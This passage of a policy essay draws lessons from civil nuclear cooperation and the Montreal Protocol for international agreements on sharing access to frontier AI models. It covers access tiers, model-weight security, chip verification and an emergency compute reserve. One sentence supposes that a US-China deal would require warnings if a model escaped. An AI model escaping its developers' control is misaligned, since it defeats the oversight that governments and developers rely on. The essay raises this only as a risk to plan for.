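Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. Miller reports that in 1978 the United States began to sell only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The group adopted the same condition in 1992. A promise like the one India gave Canada, which covered one reactor and what it produced, would no longer have been enough.

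### Did civil help spread weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether the link between civil nuclear help and weapons extended beyond cases like India. He used more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements, signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, to examine which countries later started weapons programmes or built a bomb. Countries that received help were more likely to do both, especially if they also faced military threats. This held even for help that suppliers considered innocuous, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

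The cause may run partly the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor. Fuhrmann found in his earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. Suppliers mainly helped their allies and their enemies' enemies. In 2005, for example, the United States agreed to resume nuclear sales to India, which had weapons and was still outside the treaty, partly to balance China. If this finding is right, suppliers often did not give states the reward that Article IV was supposed to provide for renouncing nuclear weapons.

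*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, which earlier research had ignored. According to Miller's summary, it found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This finding concerns fuel-cycle help, so it is not a reason to stop sending radiotherapy machines to hospitals.

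Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*. In his own research, Kroenig attributes proliferation to a narrower category of help, "sensitive" assistance such as the export of reprocessing technology. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, points out that Philipp Bleek's statistical models supported neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig. In some of them, countries that received civil nuclear help were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and suspected that his models had left out a third factor.

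Hymans thinks foreign civil nuclear help could hinder weapons programmes, because it gives scientists contacts and job offers abroad, leaving them freer to object to a secret weapons project or to leave. His example is Yugoslavia, which received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when controls were minimal. Its scientists argued with the regime or emigrated, and the nuclear programme collapsed. One country cannot establish a general rule, and Hymans accepts that civil help advanced some other countries' weapons capacity.

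Miller asked whether having a nuclear power programme makes a country more likely to seek weapons, a narrower question than Fuhrmann's. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. The last column of the table below converts his percentages into approximate numbers of weapons programmes.

| Countries in a given year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Approximate number started |
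|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Counting reactors under construction reverses the result, but the reversal depends on about three cases. Miller then controlled for wealth, industry and security threats in various combinations. The effect was not statistically significant in any of his nine main models, and seven of the estimates were in the direction of lower risk. In one of the other two models, countries with nuclear power had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases. His results are therefore stronger evidence against a large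 effect than against a moderate one.

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor, so Miller does not count them as having a programme. Training and research reactors may spread useful skills early, while a working power industry gives a government something to lose. Most power reactors need enriched fuel, and when Miller wrote, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type. In 1975 and 1976 the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French reprocessing plant, partly by holding up finance for a power reactor, and South Korea gave way. Its power programme helped restrain it because the country still needed foreign suppliers.

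### The Montreal Protocol's package

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Rich countries used most CFCs at the time, but China and India expected to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of households, and the CFCs in those refrigerators could have cancelled out cuts elsewhere.

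The Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals about ten extra years. Rich countries had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. The developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and stop in 2010. The intermediate targets let other governments see in 2005 whether a country was on course.

In 1990 governments added a Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment and saves $200,000 in running costs, the extra cost is $800,000. The Fund also capped its support for household refrigeration at $13.76 for each kilogram of CFCs that a project eliminates from annual use. A factory that eliminated 60,000 kilograms a year could receive up to $825,600, so the Fund would cover the whole $800,000. At 40,000 kilograms the cap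 would be $550,400, and the factory would have to pay the remaining $249,600.

The Fund does not pay for capacity installed after a cut-off date, which for CFCs was July 1995. Without that rule, a company could have built a CFC plant just to get paid for converting it. A climate scheme had roughly this problem in the 2000s, when it paid chemical plants so much to destroy a waste gas that some appear to have produced more of it. The Fund's executive committee has seven developing and seven developed countries, and if they vote, a decision needs a majority of each group. Recipients therefore have a real say over the money. The proposed UN fund for AI would have to offer the same to satisfy the countries demanding a part in writing the rules.

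Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, unless the non-member could show that it met the same limits. Further rules covered products such as refrigerators. South Korea, which exported many appliances and cars, joined in 1992. China and India had refused to join without financial help. After members agreed to create the Fund, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

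Donor governments agreed to contribute roughly $4.7 billion for 1991 to 2023, an average of less than $150 million a year, and a further $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Countries have cut production and use of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99% since 1990. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Rich countries paid for their own cuts, so these results are not all due to the Fund. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the trade limits, but China and India had made clear that they would not join without the money.

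### Why the results differed

Manufacturers could replace CFCs without giving up refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, was already developing alternatives and expected to sell them, so regulation gave the company a new market as it closed the old one. Some substitutes still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce. For a country that feels threatened, the closest substitute for its own nuclear bomb is an ally's protection, which Japan and West Germany had. India had no comparable guarantee after China tested a bomb in 1964.

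Compliance was also easier to measure. Governments report how much of a chemical their companies make, import and export, and these reports can be checked against trading partners' records and measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. By contrast, a secret centrifuge plant releases very little that anyone could detect from another country.

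The most important difference is whether the shared technology can itself cause the harm that the agreement is meant to prevent. A factory that receives a CFC-free production line cannot use it to destroy more ozone, so donors could share it widely without that risk. A research reactor can make plutonium for a bomb, and running one teaches engineers skills that a weapons programme needs.

### What carries over to AI

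AI help could resemble either case, depending on what a producer state shares.

| What one side shares | Can the recipient get the benefits without the danger? | Can outsiders check compliance? | Is the shared technology itself safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear technology | Partly, by importing fuel | Fairly well at declared sites, poorly at secret ones | No |
| CFC-free equipment | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
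| Model weights | Sometimes, with a narrower model | Hardly, once copies exist | No, for a model with dangerous abilities |
| Managed access to a model | Often, with safeguards on | Mostly, through the developer's logs | Partly |
| Help with security and testing | Yes | Partly, through audits | Mostly |

The nuclear record favours supplying a service over handing over the means to produce it. A country that imports reactor fuel still needs its supplier next year, while a country with its own enrichment plant may not. Giving a state managed access to a model is more like supplying fuel, while giving it the weights is more like supplying the plant. With managed access, however, harm can follow misuse almost immediately. Turning diverted fuel into a weapon usually takes weeks or months, during which inspectors may notice, but someone with access to a powerful cyber model could break into a hospital's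 computers the same afternoon. The developer would have to monitor use as it happened, because cutting off future access would come too late.

The inspection rule of 1978 also has a counterpart in AI. A producer state that lets a foreign government host a model could ask that government to secure all its large data centres, including those that hold none of the producer's models. Because inspectors cannot reliably detect copying, this condition would be more useful for preventing theft than for detecting it.

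The Multilateral Fund's method suits safety measures whose costs can be identified. Ghana could claim the extra cost of guarding a data centre that holds a foreign model, or of hiring staff to investigate incidents. A cut-off date would stop a government from building an insecure data centre and then charging donors to fix it. But AI safety has no unit of measurement comparable to kilograms of CFCs. Donors could confirm that Ghana had hired ten investigators without knowing whether its systems had become safer, so they would have to pay for work done instead of results.

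The trade limits would be the hardest part to copy. The United States and Western Europe made most of the world's CFCs and joined the Protocol at the start, so staying outside meant losing suppliers and customers. If the governments that signed the Paris Declaration refused to trade in AI with non-signatories such as the United States and China, they would mostly be cutting themselves off from the best models.

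## What form could an agreement on access, benefits and safety take?

A penalty for staying outside an agreement works only if the members control something that outsiders need. In AI, that means advanced chips or the best models. Most researchers who have proposed international agreements would use one or the other to reward countries that accept safety rules. They wrote between 2023 and 2025, before the US government began deciding which foreigners could use particular models. No government has adopted any of their proposals in full, but the proposals contain many of the terms an agreement would need.

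### The main proposals

| Proposal | The exchange | Members | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored access for allies | Use of leading models, for safeguards at home | The United States and its allies | The producer can end access |
| AI agency and chip treaty | Advanced chips, for safety rules and inspections | Any compliant state, though probably American allies first | Members stop selling chips to violators |
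| Allied partnership | Use of a joint model, for money, chips, energy and skilled people | The United States, allies and companies | Allies can leave; the United States controls the main site |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Suitable models, for fees or for joining a safety agreement | Most states, except likely abusers | Loss of membership |
| Joint development by middle powers | Guaranteed use of a joint model, for contributions | Mid-sized economies | Licence terms |
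| Payments from exceptional profits | Money, with nothing owed in return | Companies, with recipients worldwide | The courts, if the promise is a contract |

In the simplest agreement, a producer state gives allies monitored access to its best models. In return, the allies regulate their own developers and stop dangerous technology from spreading. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) describes an American-led coalition of roughly this kind. The producer could limit access by offering only an older model, a slower service or a model built for one task. Because the producer can switch it off, this access is a modest reward. It might persuade a country like Norway to tighten its export rules, but a country asked to abandon its own frontier programme would want something it could keep, such as a copy of the model.

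Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA. It would write safety standards for frontier training, check that companies follow them and help other countries use AI. He expects it to grow out of the network of AI security institutes, start by checking published documents and perhaps inspect data centres much later. The IAEA took about 13 years to agree on its model inspection rules.

A treaty on chips would give the agency some power, because members would sell large numbers of the most advanced chips only to states that followed the agency's rules. Members of the nuclear treaty may likewise export nuclear material only under inspection. Chips become outdated quickly, so a state that broke the rules would fall behind within a few years even if it kept the chips it had. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start a register of chip owners. Inspectors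 could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded signal and timing the response, because a slow response may mean the chip is farther away than its owner claims.

The American chip rule of November 2026 also uses access to chips as leverage, but unlike the treaty Belfield proposes, it gives Malaysia no way to earn a right to chips by adopting safety rules.

Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution affected how much technology it received and how soon it got the aircraft. Allies would use the joint model through a central service, or license domestic organisations to run copies. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national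 one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, but Washington's treatment of its allies in 2026 supports the feasibility ranking.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would work more like a purchasing agency. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes governments and donors pooling money to buy access from developers, or to pay them to build what poorer countries need. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. Another is the IAEA's bank of reactor fuel, which can help a country whose supplier has cut it off. An AI equivalent of the fuel bank would need its own copy of a model or a contract that stayed in force under an export order, and it is hard to imagine a developer offering either for a model like Mythos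 5.

Ho and colleagues add that the Collaborative could reserve its stronger models for countries that join a safety agreement. They are less sure that the Collaborative would be a good way to help poor countries develop, because weak infrastructure and schooling often hold those countries back more than lack of access does.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies develop their own models instead of asking the producers for access. The countries would share a few core research sites, connect their data centres and license the resulting models to members. Some licences could go to everyone, while others could reflect what each country had contributed. Because the members would have different interests, none could easily cut off the rest. Five large data centres planned in the EU are each due to hold at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Their combined capacity would be about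 half of what the United States had in October 2025, and American companies have kept building since. The plan also relies on American chips, so members protected from a ban on models could still be denied the hardware to train the next one.

Payments from exceptional profits would require no agreement about models. Under the Windfall Clause, companies would owe money once their profits passed a threshold, which could be a fraction of world economic output. If it were 1%, a company would owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion a year, which no company has come close to doing. Signing therefore costs a company little now, but the promise would bring no money to a country that needs help next year. Companies can also abandon voluntary limits on profit. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and intended the excess for its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured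 in 2025. Dennis and colleagues describe an alternative in which a public fund buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends abroad. This would depend less on the companies' goodwill, though somebody would have to pay for the shares.

### Drafting the clauses

A fuller agreement could combine these plans with lessons from the influenza contracts and the restrictions of 2026. The deadlines and amounts suggested here are illustrative.

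States would first have to agree on who qualifies for access. A country might need a law against serious misuse of AI, an office that answers incident warnings at any hour, and an agency able to vet the organisations that get access. Assessors from several member states could decide on an application within 60 days and give written reasons. Kenya, for example, could then earn access by meeting published conditions, which it cannot do under the American list of trusted partners. A hospital in a country that did not qualify could apply separately if a member government agreed to supervise it.

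Countries that qualify could choose among tiers of access, with stricter duties for the more dangerous ones.

| Tier | What users get | Who could have it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Ordinary models with safeguards on | Anyone in a member country | The developer's usual terms |
| Defensive | A cyber model that refuses fewer requests | Incident response teams, hospitals, banks, utilities | Vet staff; test only their own systems; tell software makers about flaws |
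| Evaluation | Reduced safeguards and some of the model's internals | AI security institutes | Work on isolated machines; restrict who sees the results |
| Hosted | A copy in a local data centre | Licensed operators | Accept inspections; leave the encryption keys with the developer |

The general tier would also need terms on price. Dennis and colleagues calculated in 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month. That was about 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A developer could charge less in poorer countries, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Discounts for named clinics, schools and ministries would be harder to abuse.

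Security matters most in the hosted tier. RAND, an American research organisation, distinguishes five levels of protection for model weights. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the top two should resist attacks by states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level. A producer could not reasonably ask Ghana to guard a copy better than the developer guards the original. The producer could wait until both Ghana and the developer meet the level a model requires. Until then, it could let Ghana host older models and use the newest through the developer's servers.

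Developers and recipients should report incidents to each other. A developer would warn the owner of an affected system within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect a break-in, and send a fuller account within two weeks. A recipient would also have 24 hours to tell the developer about a stolen account or an attack carried out with the model. A country would not lose access for reporting an incident, unless the report revealed serious negligence.

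The detail of the test results that each party receives could depend on its tier of access. Every member would receive a summary of a new model's abilities and safeguards before the model went on sale in its country. Defensive users would also learn which kinds of software the model attacks well, while only the institutes would see the prompts and methods. A bank regulator in Nairobi could then prepare for a new cyber model without receiving instructions for defeating the model's filters.

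The withdrawal clause would address what happened in June 2026, when foreign users lost two models without warning. Users might get 90 days' notice when a developer retires a model. In an emergency the producer could restrict access at once, but it would have to give reasons within 48 hours and keep an older model available. The restriction would lapse after 14 days unless the producer renewed it with fresh reasons. The June restriction lasted 18 days, so it would have needed one renewal.

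Disputes would need a quick first ruling, because a hospital under attack cannot wait a year. A panel of three people with security clearance could decide within ten days whether a restriction met the agreed conditions. Producers are unlikely to let the panel order them to restore a model they consider dangerous. The panel could instead award money or extra access later, which would give producers some reason to keep restrictions short.

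Many of these clauses could go into contracts between developers and a body that acts for the recipients, as WHO does for influenza. Companies could agree to the tiers, security duties, prices, incident warnings, ordinary notice periods and arbitration of financial disputes. Governments would have to decide who qualifies, what their own institutes share and when they may use export controls against members. Contracts with developers could not settle the last point, because an export order would override a developer's promise of notice.

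### The cost of reserved capacity

The contracts could also reserve computing capacity for emergencies, such as an attack on hospitals in several member countries. Suppose a developer sells each unit of capacity for 10 and spends 4 on running it. If it sells members 100 units for the running cost that other customers would have bought at full price, it forgoes 6 on each, or 600 in total. If those units would otherwise have stood idle, it forgoes nothing. In either case, donating the units would cost the developer another 4 each.

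| Terms for the 100 units | Cost when demand fills capacity | Cost when the units would be idle |
|---|---|---|
| Sold at running cost | 600 | 0 |
| Donated | 1,000 | 400 |

At full demand, the developer loses a tenth of its earnings if it sells the reserve at cost and a sixth if it donates it. The full-demand column was probably closer to reality for the strongest models in 2026, given officials' worries about Anthropic's capacity.

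A reserve that sat idle between emergencies would cost the developer 600 in every period of full demand. The developer would lose less by selling the reserved units at 8 each to customers who can tolerate interruptions, such as researchers whose calculations can wait. It would lose 200 in a normal period and 600 in an emergency. If one period in 20 is an emergency, the average loss is 220 per period. Member governments could pay the developer a fee of 220 each period, plus the running cost of 400 whenever they used the reserve. Buying the same 100 units permanently would cost them 1,000 per period.

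The developer would be most tempted to break the contract during an emergency, because other customers would pay more. If they offered 30 per unit, the developer would lose 2,600 by selling the reserve at cost, so a smaller penalty might not deter it. The agreement also has to name who can call on the reserve. If the producer state decides, its own agencies will probably come first. Members would also need accounts and regular practice before an emergency.

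### Objections and replies

Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could let more people misuse powerful models, and that a more crowded market could push developers to cut back on safety testing. They suggest keeping models on the developer's servers and limiting how far users can modify them. This would guard well against theft, but less well against a government that qualifies for defensive access and then uses the model to attack a neighbour, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding it. The developer's logs might reveal such an attack, but possibly too late.

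Refusing access has limited value too, because countries can turn to open models, which come with no duty to report incidents or vet users. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that these models were more than six months behind closed ones overall, but only about three months behind on some abilities. This argument is weaker for specialised cyber models, and it would fail if governments stopped developers from releasing strong open models.

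Producers may feel that they gain too little. Kenya can offer little beyond early evidence of attacks and some assurance that its data centres will not serve people whom other countries have cut off. That may justify general access and a few defensive accounts, but probably not a hosted frontier model. Producers also hope to win customers abroad, though this has not made them very generous so far. According to Dennis and colleagues, the American export-credit agency approved only about $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

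Recipients have reason to doubt promises of access. The two sides could move in small steps, with a recipient tightening its controls on chips as its access grew. The producer could also place money with a third party, who would pay it to the recipients if the producer broke the agreement. But neither measure would help if AI eventually made a producer so powerful that no penalty mattered to it. A government that takes this possibility seriously should value benefits it can keep, such as repaired software, trained staff and copies of safer models, more than a promise of access to future models.

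Another objection is that a treaty binds states, but companies own the models. States can bind the companies through their own laws. Belfield would let a company assemble very many advanced chips only if it accepted safety rules, and a government could add a duty to maintain the emergency reserve. The government could also buy the capacity at the market price, which would cost taxpayers 1,000 in the example and the developer nothing. Without such a law, directors could defend a reserve with a fee to shareholders more easily than a donation.

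A pact may cover too little if it leaves out China or the United States. All other countries together have about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, based on figures from Abecassis and colleagues. They could still buy access jointly, agree on a format for test results and warn each other about incidents. But they could not slow a dangerous project in China or the United States, or guarantee themselves the use of either country's models.

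### A club, a bilateral deal or a universal treaty

| | Allied club | US-China deal | Universal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing capacity in 2025 | About 80% with the United States and the EU | About 90% | Nearly all, if both producers join |
| Access for other countries | Good for members | Probably none | Promised to all, but likely to be weak |
| Most useful for | Defensive access and sensitive test results | Incident warnings and limits on the riskiest work | Common definitions and minimum reporting duties |
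| Main weakness | Leaves out China and many poorer countries | Other countries have no say | Slow to negotiate and easy to dilute |

A club of allies could start soonest, because its members already exchange intelligence and some of them supply the chip industry. Belfield thinks the agency he proposes would probably begin without China, given US-Chinese rivalry and American fears of espionage. Ho and colleagues note that a small group decides faster but may find it harder to bring in other countries later. Those countries would have to accept rules they had no part in writing.

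A club's membership also affects who gains power from it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing designed around American interests could reinforce American dominance and leave poorer countries with little independence. They suggest that India could bargain for better terms because it is the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. India has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that does not require it to represent other countries. It could still agree to support a club only if the club admits any country that meets the published criteria.

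A deal between the United States and China would cover the most computing capacity with the fewest signatures. It could require each government to announce very large training runs and to warn the other if a model escaped. Belfield suggests that his allied partnership could show a rival edited risk assessments and test results to reassure it that there was no secret project. Neither side would let the other use its best cyber model, so the agreement would be about safety and include little on access. It could make access worse for everyone else if the two governments agreed to keep their strongest models at home.

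A universal treaty would give every country a vote, but its supporters want different things from it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose strict audits for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and an international network of AI security institutes that could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The proposals they review would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. By Belfield's figures, the lowest limit would have covered GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, while GPT-4 used about twice the highest. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe, so governments would argue about both the limit and the evidence for a pause.

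Chinese organisations have also supported a universal approach. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Western universities, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It treats export controls as an obstacle to cooperation, whereas Belfield would use them to enforce the rules. Negotiators of a universal treaty would have to settle that disagreement or leave chips out, which would remove the treaty's most practical penalty.

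A club that admits any qualifying country looks like the best starting point for an agreement on access. It could use contracts with a few developers and add members without renegotiating the whole agreement. The United States and China could develop their incident channel separately, and the UN could work on common definitions and reporting deadlines that both groups might adopt. But the club depends on the United States accepting limits on how it withdraws access. If it refuses, its allies could still buy ordinary services together and run open models on their own machines, but they could not depend on access to the strongest American models.
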